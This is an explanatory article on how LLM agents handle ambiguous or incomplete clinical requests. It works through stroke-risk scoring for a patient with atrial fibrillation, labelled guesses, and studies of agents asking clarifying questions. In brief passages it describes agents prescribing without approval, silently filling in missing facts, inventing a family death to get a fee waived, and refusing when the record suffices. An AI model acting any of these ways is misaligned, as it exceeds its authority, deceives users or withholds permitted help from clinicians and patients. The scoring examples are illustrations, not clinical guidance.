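# Keeping AI agents faithful to unclear instructions and free of speculation in medical diagnosis

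## What faithfulness to a task means, and why diagnosis makes it hard

An LLM agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that uses tools to work through a task in several steps. In medicine, those tools may include a search of the patient's record, a risk calculator or a form for ordering tests. A doctor who asks an agent for help with a diagnosis may type only a line, and the patient's record may have gaps. The agent can then answer from what it has, ask a question, decline to answer, or pass the case to a clinician. People who build, study and use these systems disagree about which it should do, and much of the disagreement comes from different views of what it means to carry out a task faithfully.

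### Agents and their tasks

Ahn (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence (AI) agents ready for medicine and biomedical research?*, defines an agent as a system that pursues a goal by repeatedly observing information, choosing an action, taking in the result and revising its next step. A chatbot that answers one question at a time is not an agent by this definition. In many agents, the language model writes a structured command, and the surrounding software (the "harness") carries it out and returns the result to the model for use in the next step. Whoever sets up the harness therefore decides which records the model can access and which actions need a person's approval.

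Those decisions matter more than the label "agent". Ahn points out that an agent choosing among approved clinical calculators carries a very different risk from one that writes orders, messages patients or changes a treatment plan. The freedom that makes an agent faster also lets an early mistake affect all the later steps.

Task fidelity is the degree to which an agent does what the user asked, within the limits it was given, without adding unsupported content. An agent can fail at any one of these while meeting the others. If a doctor asks for a conclusion about one patient and gets a textbook summary of stroke prevention, the agent has failed, even if the summary is correct. It also fails if it reaches the right conclusion but then prescribes a drug without permission, or supports the conclusion with an invented blood test result. An overly cautious agent can also fail by refusing to answer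 when the patient's record contains enough information.

Instructions are often vaguest about the limits of what an agent may do. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) holds that an agent's plans should stay inside its defined scope of autonomy unless a clinician explicitly approves more, and it treats the distinction between recommending an action and executing it as critical. In one of its examples, an agent with the goal "optimize anticoagulation for this patient" might retrieve guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring programme. The instruction doesn't specify whether the agent may also change the dose.

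### An unclear request about a blood thinner

Suppose a doctor tells an agent, "Sort out whether this man with atrial fibrillation needs a blood thinner." Atrial fibrillation is a chaotic rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart. Clots can form there and travel to the brain, and without treatment the risk of a stroke from a blocked artery rises about fivefold (Rienstra, Tzeis and colleagues, 2024, *Spotlight on the 2024 ESC/EACTS management of atrial fibrillation guidelines*). Blood thinners (anticoagulants) prevent many of these strokes but make bleeding more likely, so wrongly giving or wrongly withholding them can hurt the patient. The man's record shows that he is 71, has high blood pressure (hypertension) and does not have heart failure. It has no entry for diabetes or an earlier stroke.

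The request is ambiguous. "Sort out" could mean "work out his risk and tell me", or it could mean "deal with it", including writing the prescription. Placing an order when the doctor wanted only an assessment is the worse mistake, because it starts a treatment that nobody decided on, whereas only assessing the risk when the doctor wanted an order causes some delay.

Now suppose the doctor adds, "Just tell me his stroke risk." The request is no longer ambiguous, but the agent still cannot give a definite answer because it does not know whether the man has diabetes or has had a stroke. This second problem is underspecification, where the request is clear but facts needed to fulfil it are missing. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and adds that ambiguity is easier to notice, because the competing readings are in the wording, while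 nothing in the request shows that a fact is missing.

The remedies also differ. Only the doctor can say what "sort out" meant. The missing facts could come from the patient, an old discharge letter or, for diabetes, a blood test, and an agent with the right tools might find them without troubling the doctor. An agent will therefore ask too much if it questions the doctor about every uncertainty, and it will never learn whether it was supposed to place the order if it only searches for more information.

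How much the missing facts matter depends on the rule for turning facts into a decision. *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage et al., 2001) combined two older schemes into a simple rule, the CHADS2 score. The score adds up points for five stroke risk factors, and a total of 2 or more counts as high risk.

| Risk factor | Points | This man |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | No: 0 |
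| Hypertension | 1 | Yes: 1 |
| Age 75 or over | 1 | Aged 71: 0 |
| Diabetes | 1 | No entry: 0 or 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief, passing blockage) | 2 | No entry: 0 or 2 |
| Total | | Between 1 and 4 |

The man scores 1 if he has neither condition, 2 if he has only diabetes, 3 if he has only had an earlier stroke, and 4 if both apply. Three of the four combinations put him at high risk, but that does not make high risk 75% likely, because the combinations are not equally common. Gage and colleagues tested the score on 1,733 older Americans with atrial fibrillation who had left hospital without a prescription for warfarin, the standard blood thinner of the time. Patients with a score of 1 had 2.8 strokes per 100 patient-years, and patients with a score of 4 had 8.5. The two blank fields in the man's record therefore leave his stroke risk uncertain by a factor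 of about three.

CHADS2 is only a simple illustration here, not a guide to care, because cardiologists now use finer scores. The 2024 European guideline uses CHA2DS2-VA. According to Rienstra and colleagues, this score keeps the older factors, doubles the points for age 75 or over, and adds one point for vascular disease and one for age 65 to 74. *Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (Arnold, 2025) summarises the current American guideline, which dates from 2023 and uses CHA2DS2-VASc, a closely related score with a further point for women. That guideline is still the basis for the care quality measures in the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2026).

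Under either of the newer scores, the man already has 2 points, one for his age and one for hypertension, so both guidelines would recommend a blood thinner whatever his history of diabetes or stroke, though his doctor would still weigh his risk of bleeding. Arnold notes that patients with a mechanical heart valve, or with moderate to severe narrowing of the mitral valve, should preferably have warfarin, while most others should have one of the newer direct-acting drugs. An agent using the current guidelines would therefore have little need to ask about diabetes before answering the doctor, but it would need to know about his valves before naming a drug. Which missing facts matter depends on the rule being applied, so an agent with an outdated rule will look for the wrong facts.

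### Why a ban on guessing would ban diagnosis

A diagnostic agent cannot be faithful to its task if it is forbidden to go beyond the record, because the task requires it to propose explanations that the record does not establish. The US National Academies' report *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a cycle in which clinicians gather information, interpret it, form a working diagnosis and then repeat the process. The working diagnosis is often a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of the conditions that could explain the patient's findings. Dinc and Ardic describe a 72-year-old with chest pain, an unclear heart tracing and a raised level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The list for this patient might include a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart, a clot in the lungs and a tear in the wall of the body's main artery. Each item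 is a hypothesis, and most will turn out to be wrong.

Clinicians also act before they are certain. The National Academies committee held that they gather information to reduce uncertainty enough to make a good decision about the next step, and that treatment can begin before the diagnosis is certain, since the patient's response is itself evidence. The committee also said that clinicians should tell the patient what the working diagnosis is and how uncertain it remains, and should check the leading hypothesis with particular care before any risky test or treatment. The question about the blood thinner concerns treatment rather than diagnosis, but it too requires a decision based on a history that is only partly known.

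An agent speculates when it makes a claim about a patient that goes beyond the evidence and doesn't mark it as a guess. Speculation is therefore narrower than guessing. Suppose a patient's record has no entry about stroke. If the agent writes "An earlier stroke would put him at high risk, and the record has no entry either way," it is offering a hypothesis and giving the grounds for it. If it writes "He has no history of stroke," it is speculating, even if the claim turns out to be true.

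Hallucination overlaps with speculation but reaches further. The word covers any model output that is false, or that neither the record nor medical evidence supports, and that the model nonetheless states as fact. An invented drug or a guideline that does not exist would count, though neither is a claim about a patient. (Usage varies: Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, apply the term to any misleading medical content from a model.)

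Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, distinguish two kinds of hallucination. Some contradict facts about the world. Others depart from the user's instructions or from the material the user supplied, and they call these failures of faithfulness. They further divide these failures into output that contradicts the material and output that the material can neither confirm nor refute. If the agent wrote that the man's blood pressure had always been normal, a doctor could catch the error by looking at the record. "He has no history of stroke" is harder to catch, because nothing in the record conflicts with it.

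Such a claim is even harder to see inside a calculation. The agent might assume that a past stroke or diabetes would be in the notes, enter zero for both and report a CHADS2 score of 1. The addition is correct, but two of the five inputs are guesses, and the doctor can't tell this from the score alone. Filling in a missing fact with a plausible value and reasoning as if someone had observed it is called imputation. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on clinical scores with some of the facts removed, uses the same word for this error. The assumption about the stroke is not absurd, and a doctor in a hurry might make it too. With a note saying "assuming no diabetes and no earlier stroke", the same score would be ordinary clinical reasoning that the next reader could check.

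That note matters even more because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Passerini and colleagues argue that well-formed, confident prose encourages this bias, and that users are most likely to miss errors in subjects they know least. The doctor who most needs help with a case is therefore likely to miss a guess that the agent has not marked.

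### Six answers and three disagreements

What, then, should the agent do about the man with atrial fibrillation? Six answers have serious support:

- The agent should answer at once from what the record holds and mark each guess as a guess, so that the doctor learns straight away that the risk is high if the man has diabetes or has had a stroke.
- It should first ask for whatever would change the answer, starting with the earlier stroke, which alone would settle the matter if he had had one.
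- It should withhold a verdict for as long as the evidence leaves the score on both sides of the threshold.
- Its developers should have it check each step against a clinical guideline, a published protocol for which findings, tests and treatments are appropriate, so that the right score and the right list of facts come from medicine's own rules.
- Developers should train the model further on this kind of task until asking, abstaining and keeping within its instructions become its normal behaviour.
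- The agent may prepare whatever it likes, but a clinician must approve the result before anything happens to the patient.

Several of these approaches could work together, and their supporters disagree mainly on three questions. The first is whether language models can tell when they know enough, since an agent that cannot will ask, answer and abstain at the wrong times. The second is whether an agent should follow a request based on an error, for example if the doctor wrote that the man had never had a stroke but an old letter in the file reported one. The third is whether results from simulated cases hold with real patients and records, since written test cases rarely include a misfiled letter or a patient who has forgotten the name of his illness. Ahn's review counts simulated settings and narrow benchmarks among the main weaknesses of the evidence on medical agents.

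## Answering from what is known and marking the guess

In the first of the six answers, the agent takes the most likely reading of the request, works out as much as the record supports, and tells the doctor what it assumed. The doctor gets something useful right away and can correct a wrong assumption in a few words.

The first reason to answer from what is known and mark the guess is that asking a question has drawbacks. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agents cope when parts of their instructions are missing, identifies three. A question interrupts the person's work, it holds up the agent until the answer arrives, and too many questions erode trust. In a clinic, the question interrupts a doctor who has other patients waiting. It may also be wasted, because the doctor may know nothing about the man's history beyond what is in the record.

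Many gaps don't affect the answer, like the missing entry on diabetes under the newer stroke scores. An agent that stops to ask about them only delays its answer. The National Academies committee described how clinicians also act on working diagnoses and revise them later. If developers held an agent to a stricter standard, it would give no answer early in a case, when a second opinion is most useful to the doctor.

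### The developers' own rules

OpenAI includes a version of this view in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI argues that models need good judgement for situations their instructions do not address and must stay faithful to what people intend. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the Spec in which a person is comparing job offers. The model may rely on a preference the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes the assumption visible and lets the person correct it.

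In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that when a question has several readings, the model should try to cover all of them, and should ask for clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI also limits guesswork, because a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the Spec in which a user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

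Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes OpenAI's more concrete advice to developers, from a guide to a model the company released in November 2026. The guide's sample prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop to ask only when the scope of the task changes significantly, when it is blocked, or when the decision belongs to the user, and it should check before doing anything irreversible. The guide also points developers to a tool that lets the model ask the user a question while continuing any work that doesn't depend on the answer, which removes much of the waiting but still interrupts the user.

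Under this advice, an agent told to "sort out whether this man needs a blood thinner" would calculate the score and draft a recommendation, because the doctor can discard both, but would wait for approval before placing an order. In the previous year's Spec, OpenAI (2025) asked models to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals". Its example was a model that deletes every file on a user's desktop when asked to tidy it. Writing a prescription is also sensitive in this sense, unlike adding up a score.

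Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic concedes that Claude's outputs may not always match the constitution's ideals. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of behaviour, including personality and tone, so they do not measure how often the models handled unclear requests properly.

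### A medical note as the pattern

Medical notes already mark guesses by separating what someone observed, what they inferred and what they verified. In *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Lourdes Bahamonde (2026) argues that hallucinations do harm by blurring these distinctions. Bahamonde adds that an unverified statement is not necessarily false.

A conventional note has separate places for what the patient reports, what the examination and tests found, what the clinician makes of it, and what happens next. If the man with atrial fibrillation mentions "a funny turn" some years ago when he could not speak, that belongs with what he reports. "Possible transient ischaemic attack" belongs with the clinician's interpretation, and an old discharge letter might later confirm it. An agent can wrongly write that he has had an attack, or it can drop the story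 because nobody has confirmed it and score him zero for earlier strokes. The second mistake is easy to take for caution, and it could leave his stroke score two points too low.

Abridge, whose software drafts notes from recorded consultations, already sorts claims this way. It classes a claim as "directly supported" if it matches the transcript with no assumptions added, and as an inference if nobody stated it outright but it follows reasonably from what was said. Abridge rates the clinical severity of a claim separately, which is sensible because a reasonable inference about a drug allergy can still kill someone if it is wrong. This account comes from the company itself and does not include any measure of how well doctors use such labels.

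For the blood thinner, an answer on this pattern might read:

> I took this as a request for an assessment and have not ordered anything. He is 71 and has hypertension, and the record states that he does not have heart failure. From this I infer that he scores at least 2 on CHA2DS2-VA, and at that score the 2024 European guideline recommends a blood thinner. I found no entry on diabetes or earlier stroke, but either would raise the score without changing the recommendation. I also found no entry on his heart valves. A mechanical valve, or moderate to severe narrowing of the mitral valve, would favour warfarin. His bleeding risk still needs a review.

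The opening line deals with the ambiguity of "sort out", and the last paragraph with the missing facts. The doctor knows what to check before choosing a drug, even though the agent has asked no questions. The layout works well here partly because the newer score happens to be enough to answer the main question. If the hospital still used CHADS2, the agent would have to report a score somewhere between 1 and 4, which would not be enough for a decision, however carefully the agent labelled it.

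### How often agents guess wrong

Labeling a guess is of limited use if the guess is usually wrong. Pu and colleagues measured this outside medicine, using tasks from three existing test sets, which covered office work in a simulated software company, repairs to real software, and jobs that call for a range of software tools. They chose tasks on which agents did reasonably well with full instructions, then removed parts of the instructions.

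Their method, LHAW, starts with a language model that splits each instruction into pieces and sorts them into four kinds. A goal is what the agent should produce. A constraint is a threshold, rule or method it should follow, an input is the file or data source it should use, and context is background knowledge that the instruction takes for granted. The model then gives each piece two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality reflects how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability reflects how easily the agent could recover the right one. The ranking formula is:

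priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The name of a file to be created scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because only the user knows it. An input file that the agent could find by listing the folder's contents scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. For the final test set, the software deleted one or two pieces and smoothed the wording. One payroll task told the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version still named both files and the columns of the finished spreadsheet, but no longer mentioned the calculation.

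Agents then attempted each altered task several times, and Pu and colleagues sorted the tasks by the results. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some attempts succeeded but the attempts ended in different states, and benign if all attempts reached the same successful end. The researchers discarded tasks that the deletion had turned into different but complete ones, as when "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users". Such cases are a concern for anyone who relies on marked guesses, because a doctor's request can lose a detail in the same way and still look complete, so the agent would not know it had a guess to mark.

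The final set has 285 altered tasks. Pu and colleagues ran five models on the office and tool tasks and four on the software repairs. The table gives the share of tasks that a model failed in all three attempts when it could not ask anyone, from the best model to the worst.

| Class of gap | Tool tasks | Office work | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 86–92% | 85–98% | 55–100% |
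| Divergent | 23–47% | 47–64% | 0–18% |
| Benign | 0–10% | 10–27% | 0–11% |

The top row is high partly because a gap was put in that class only if every attempt used for sorting failed. The office figures also include failures unrelated to the gaps, because agents often failed those tasks even with complete instructions. Agents had three attempts, so a doctor who gets a single answer would see more errors than the table shows.

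The divergent row is more informative. With full instructions, the models completed between 83% and 100% of the divergent tool tasks in at least one of three attempts. When the instructions had a gap, they failed between a quarter and a half of these tasks. The effect of a gap also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 45% of the outcome-critical software repairs, while GPT-5.2 completed none.

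Of the 233 altered office tasks that the researchers first generated, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 were divergent, only 15 were benign, and 18 were discarded as new tasks. The low benign count does not refute the claim that many gaps are harmless, because the method selects for missing details that are important and hard to guess, unlike a sample of ordinary requests. The results show that harmful gaps are easy to create, but not how common they are in a clinic.

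On the tool tasks, success depended heavily on what was missing. Models succeeded on 75% to 92% of the tasks that lacked context, though there were only about a dozen of these, and on 31% to 37% of those that lacked a constraint. Models seem to be good at supplying background but poor at supplying somebody else's threshold. Vague wording did more harm than leaving a detail out. When the software replaced a detail with a phrase such as "the file", 173 of the altered office tasks were outcome-critical, compared with 146 when it deleted the detail. Pu and colleagues suggest that a vague phrase ("sort out" is another example) makes an agent more likely to make a confident wrong assumption, whereas an omission may help it notice that something is missing.

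The researchers also gave the agents a simulated user to question. Success on the outcome-critical tool tasks rose from between 8% and 14% to between 52% and 76%, but barely changed on the benign ones. In another test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting to help or that the user was a busy executive. Across 300 attempts, the model asked 266 questions in the first condition and averaged 64.9% progress through the tasks, compared with 124 questions and 56% progress in the second. Losing about nine points of progress to avoid interrupting the user might be acceptable for a spreadsheet, but it is harder to defend for a prescription.

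These results show how often an agent's unaided guess is wrong, but not how much it helps to label the guess. LHAW scores the finished work, so an agent that wrote "I assumed you wanted gross pay" got the same mark as one that assumed it silently, even though a real user could have quickly corrected the first agent. Finding out how many of those errors a clear label would let users correct would require an experiment in which people read the answers.

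### Guessing at the start of a case

A diagnostic agent has to guess most at the start of a case, when it has the least information. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, published in JAMA Network Open in April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 written cases and collected 16,254 responses, as Business Standard reports. Every model failed on more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. Failure rates fell below 40% for the final diagnosis, when the models had fuller information, and the best models got more than 90% of final diagnoses right. Arya Rao, the lead author, said the models "struggle at the open-ended start of a case".

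2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) performed poorly in navigating early clinical diagnostic* explains how the first figure was scored. The models answered a series of questions about each case, with instructions to select every option that applied. The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and medical students marked the answers against its key. Any answer that was not fully correct counted as a failure, so a model that picked four of the five right conditions failed, as did one that picked none. This scoring does not support Business Standard's reading that chatbots misdiagnosed over 80% of early cases.

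Requiring a model to judge every condition in a question correctly is a harsh standard. Suppose a question offers eight conditions, and a model judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all eight right is 0.8⁸, or about 17%.

The study's summary score also suggests that the models were often partly right. Rao and colleagues plotted each model's results in five areas of reasoning as a pentagon and divided its area by that of a reference figure. If the reference represents full marks and the five axes are evenly spaced, a model with 20% on the differential and perfect results everywhere else could reach at most 0.68. Grok 4, the top scorer, reached 0.78. The summary score must therefore have included a fair amount of credit for partly correct answers on the differential. Question format may also partly explain why the models failed less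 often at the final diagnosis, if those questions had fewer options to get right.

Rao and colleagues also found a problem that strict marking does not solve. The models settled too early on a single answer when they should have kept several conditions open. This is a more serious problem for the marked guess than any failure rate, because a doctor can use a label to judge how far to trust a listed condition, but not to notice one the model never listed. The models in this study and in LHAW are about a year old. Newer ones may consider more conditions, but neither set of results gives grounds for assuming so.

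The phrasing of a case also affects which conditions a model lists. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) used software to rewrite real patient questions sent to an online medical service as neutral clinical descriptions, keeping the medical content but removing features that come from the person asking. Several leading models then produced a differential diagnosis for each version. For scoring, other language models had drawn up reference lists of plausible conditions, highly likely conditions, and conditions too dangerous to miss.

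After the rewriting, the models' lists were shorter, and a larger share of the conditions on them were plausible. They also looked more like the even shorter lists from the physicians who had answered the original questions. But they included fewer of the highly likely conditions and fewer of the dangerous ones. Even with the patients' own wording, the models had covered those two groups much less well than their mostly plausible lists would suggest. The reference lists are a weak point because other models wrote them and nobody knew what the patients turned out to have. Coverage therefore means agreement with those models' lists, although clinicians checked samples of the automated judging.

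Li and colleagues do not call either wording better, since the right balance depends on how much risk the user can accept. Their result is still a problem for an agent that acts on the likeliest reading of a request. Restating a rambling message as a tidy clinical summary is a natural first step that a doctor would probably welcome, but it may also lead the agent to overlook a dangerous condition before it has made any guess that it could mark. One precaution would be to have the agent keep a separate list of dangerous conditions that the evidence has not yet excluded. For Dinc and Ardic's 72-year-old with chest pain, the clot in the lungs and the torn artery would stay on that list, each beside the test that could rule it out, however strongly the first results pointed to the heart.

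## Asking for the missing information first

A list of dangers that the evidence has not ruled out is useful only if somebody then rules them out. Supporters of asking first want the agent to do part of this work by identifying which missing facts could change its conclusion and asking for them before it reaches one.

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) note in *MedClarify* that patients typically report their main symptom and often leave out when it began, what other illnesses they have and which medicines they take. Doctors learn these things by asking. An agent can't reason its way to a fact that nobody has written down, and a guess labelled as one only tells the doctor that the fact is missing, possibly after the patient has gone home.

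A question can also bring up a condition that the model never listed, which labeling a guess cannot do. The simulated user's answers in the LHAW tests showed that the benefit can be large. Supporters accept that every question takes somebody's time, so they want the agent to ask only a few well-chosen questions, which requires some way to measure how useful a question would be.

### What a question is worth

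The usual measure comes from information theory, which expresses uncertainty as entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a guaranteed outcome has 0. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before asking minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer weighted by its probability.

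Suppose the man with atrial fibrillation is again the patient, this time at a hospital that still uses the old CHADS2 score. He has 1 point and needs 2 to count as high risk, so either diabetes or an earlier stroke would be enough. We'll use invented figures and say he has a 25% chance of having diabetes and, independently, a 10% chance of having had a stroke. The chance that he has neither is 0.75 × 0.90 = 67.5%, so the chance that he is at high risk is 32.5%. The entropy of his risk category is 0.91 bits, close to the 1 bit of a fair coin toss.

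If the agent asks about diabetes and the answer is yes, the man is at high risk and no uncertainty remains. If the answer is no, which happens three times in four, only the 10% chance of a stroke is left, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The average entropy after the question is therefore 0.75 × 0.47, or 0.35 bits, and the gain is 0.56 bits. By the same calculation, asking about a stroke gives a much smaller gain.

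| First question | Chance of "yes" | Bits left after "yes" | Bits left after "no" | Average bits left | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes? | 25% | 0 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Earlier stroke? | 10% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.18 |

The agent should therefore ask about diabetes first. The man needs only one more point to cross the threshold, and he is more likely to get it from diabetes than from a stroke. Many people would ask about the stroke first because it adds two points, but the extra point doesn't affect the decision. Starting with diabetes also shortens the conversation slightly, from an average of 1.9 questions to 1.75. Under the newer CHA2DS2-VA score, the man qualifies for a blood thinner whatever the answers are, so the entropy of that decision is already zero and the agent can skip both questions.

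Information gain does not measure how much harm each error would do. Suppose the doctor has time for one question and will treat the man as low risk if the answer is no. If the agent asks about diabetes, there is a 7.5% chance that the man does not have it but has had a stroke, which would be missed. If it asks about a stroke, there is a 22.5% chance that he has not had one but has diabetes, which would be missed. Diabetes is the better question if the two mistakes are equally bad. The agent should ask about the stroke if missing it is more than three times as harmful as missing diabetes.

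The effort needed to get an answer and the answer's reliability matter too. The man can say at once whether he remembers a stroke, but if nobody has ever tested him for diabetes, finding out requires a blood sample. He may also be wrong about the stroke. If patients fail to report three in ten of their earlier strokes, the information gained by asking falls from 0.18 bits to 0.12.

### An agent that calculates its next question

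For the blood thinner, the possible conclusions and the rule connecting them to the facts are known in advance. In most diagnostic work, the agent has to supply the list of conclusions itself. MedClarify, the system that Wong and colleagues built, does so in a loop of four steps:

1. A language model reads the case and lists five specific diagnoses, with a confidence score for each.
2. The model writes questions that could count against the leading diagnosis and in favour of one of the others. It adds one question that looks for conditions not yet on the list.
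3. For each question, the model redoes its list twice, once as if the patient had said yes and once as if the patient had said no. The software scores the results and picks the best question.
4. When the patient answers, the software updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each diagnosis's earlier probability by how likely that answer would be if the diagnosis were right, then rescales the results.

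The loop ends after ten questions, or earlier if the leading diagnosis passes 97% or is more than 85 percentage points ahead of the next.

Information gain makes up half of the score in the third step. Another 35% depends on how much the two imagined lists differ by chapter of the International Classification of Diseases, so a question that separates lung disease from heart disease scores higher than one that separates two kinds of pneumonia. The remaining 15% goes to questions that leave several possibilities open. This deliberately offsets information gain to keep the agent from settling too early, the fault Rao and colleagues found in their 21 models.

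One of the paper's examples is a 50-year-old man who has had severe pain in his lower chest for an hour. A simpler agent, which asked questions without calculating their value, asked ten questions, mostly about the heart, lungs and chest wall. It wrongly diagnosed acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart. MedClarify asked whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had been vomiting or had recently drunk alcohol, and correctly diagnosed an inflamed pancreas.

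Unlike the textbook definition, MedClarify's formula gives "yes" and "no" equal weight however likely each answer is. In the blood-thinner example, the gain would be 0.68 bits for diabetes and 0.50 for an earlier stroke. The order stays the same, but the stroke question now looks nearly three times as informative as it is. Even a question to which almost every patient would say no could score about 0.45 bits, as long as a rare yes would settle the case. An agent using this formula will tend to favour questions that are only informative if the patient gives an unlikely answer. That may help when the rare condition is dangerous, but the formula does not take danger into account.

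### How much the questions helped

Wong and colleagues tested the system on 469 cases from three existing collections, mostly with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Another language model played the patient. It had the full case description and could reveal one fact per question, but could not name the disease.

They first measured how much accuracy a model loses when information is missing and it asks no questions. They sorted each case's findings into six categories and hid one category at a time. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points without the laboratory results and by 16.6 without the imaging. Hiding the symptoms or the physical examination lowered it by about 7 points. A real patient could not fill the most damaging gaps by talking. The simulated patient could read out a scan result, but an agent in a clinic would have to find the scan or ask for one.

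MedClarify recovered much of the lost accuracy. On cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) with the laboratory results hidden, it was 11.5 points more accurate than the model that asked no questions and 9.8 points more accurate than the simpler questioner. With the imaging hidden, the differences were 23.7 and 22.8 points. Asking questions without calculating added less than two points in each test.

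In a harder test, the researchers hid everything except the patient's basic details and main symptom. The table shows how often the top diagnosis was right.

| Method | NEJM cases | MediQ cases | MedQA cases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial case, no questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% | 16.6% |
| Partial case, simpler questioner | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% | 37.8% |
| Partial case, MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 43.5% |
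| Full case, no questions | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% | 45.7% |

MedClarify cut diagnostic errors by about 27 percentage points compared with answering at once, from 83% of cases to 56%. Asking any sensible questions accounted for about 21 of those points, and choosing the questions by calculation added about six. When only one category of information was missing, the calculation supplied nearly all of the benefit. A likely reason is that almost any question turns up something new when the agent knows almost nothing, but finding a single gap takes a well-chosen question.

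With MedClarify's questions, the model came within about two points of its score when given the full case. But even with the full case it was wrong more than half the time, and better questions could not fix those errors. MedClarify's advantage over simple questioning also shrank with a stronger model on one collection, MediQ, where GPT-5.1 scored 48.1% with simple questioning and 50.4% with MedClarify.

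The system asked an average of 8.96 questions per case out of a maximum of ten, compared with 9.81 for the simpler questioner, so most interviews must have run close to the limit. A patient might not mind nine questions, but a doctor who had typed a one-line request probably would.

The stopping rule also depends on the agent's confidence, which is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the agent is right. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.37 for the simpler questioner and 0.16 for MedClarify. This is a clear improvement, but still a large error for a system that may stop when it is 97% sure. Wong and colleagues also concede that their simulated patients gave clear answers, while real patients hedge, contradict themselves and go off topic, so the results may overstate how well the system would work in practice.

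### Why telling a model to ask can backfire

Earlier models had done worse when prompted to ask questions. In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) turned medical exam questions into simulated consultations between two programs. The Patient system held the full record, split into single facts, and answered each question with the relevant ones. The Expert system began with the patient's age, sex and main complaint. At each turn, it could ask another question or choose one of the listed answers.

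Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were each tested as the Expert. The models never asked questions unless the prompt explicitly gave them that option. When it did, their accuracy was 11.3% lower than when they answered from the same limited information without asking questions.

The main difficulty was deciding when to ask and when to stop. The researchers made this decision a separate step, in which the model rated its confidence before each turn, for example on a five-point scale that included "somewhat confident". If the rating fell below a threshold, the Expert asked another question. Having the model explain its reasoning first and averaging several ratings made the check more reliable. Such checks improved accuracy by 22.3%, though it was still 10.3% lower than when the models had the full record. Removing irrelevant material and reformatting the conversation also helped, which suggests that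 the transcript had been distracting the model.

This fits the later results. On cases from the same collection, Wong and colleagues' simpler questioner raised accuracy by 15 points. It used a newer model, and a separate program condensed each answer into a sentence for the case notes and discarded replies that contained no information. The questioner also had to name the disease, whereas *MediQ* offered a list of options, from which a model can often guess correctly without asking anything, so the score without questions is harder to beat. Researchers have since tried training as well as prompting. *ALFA* (2025) trained models to ask better clinical questions and tested them on the MediQ consultations.

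### Noticing that an instruction is incomplete

In these medical tests, the agent learns from the system's design that facts may be missing and that someone can supply them. A doctor's one-line request doesn't include that information. Studies of programming agents are closer to this situation, because a programmer's request can also look complete when it isn't.

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, used 500 real reports of software problems that human reviewers had judged complete enough to act on. GPT-4o shortened each report, removing much of the detail, especially code and error messages. Agents then attempted the repairs with the full report, with the short report alone, or with the short report and a simulated user they could question. The simulated user had the full report and knew which files needed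 changing. If asked for anything else, it replied that it did not have that information.

All six models solved significantly more problems when they could question the user, with improvements of up to 74% over the short report alone. None did as well as it did with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89% of its full-report success rate, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%.

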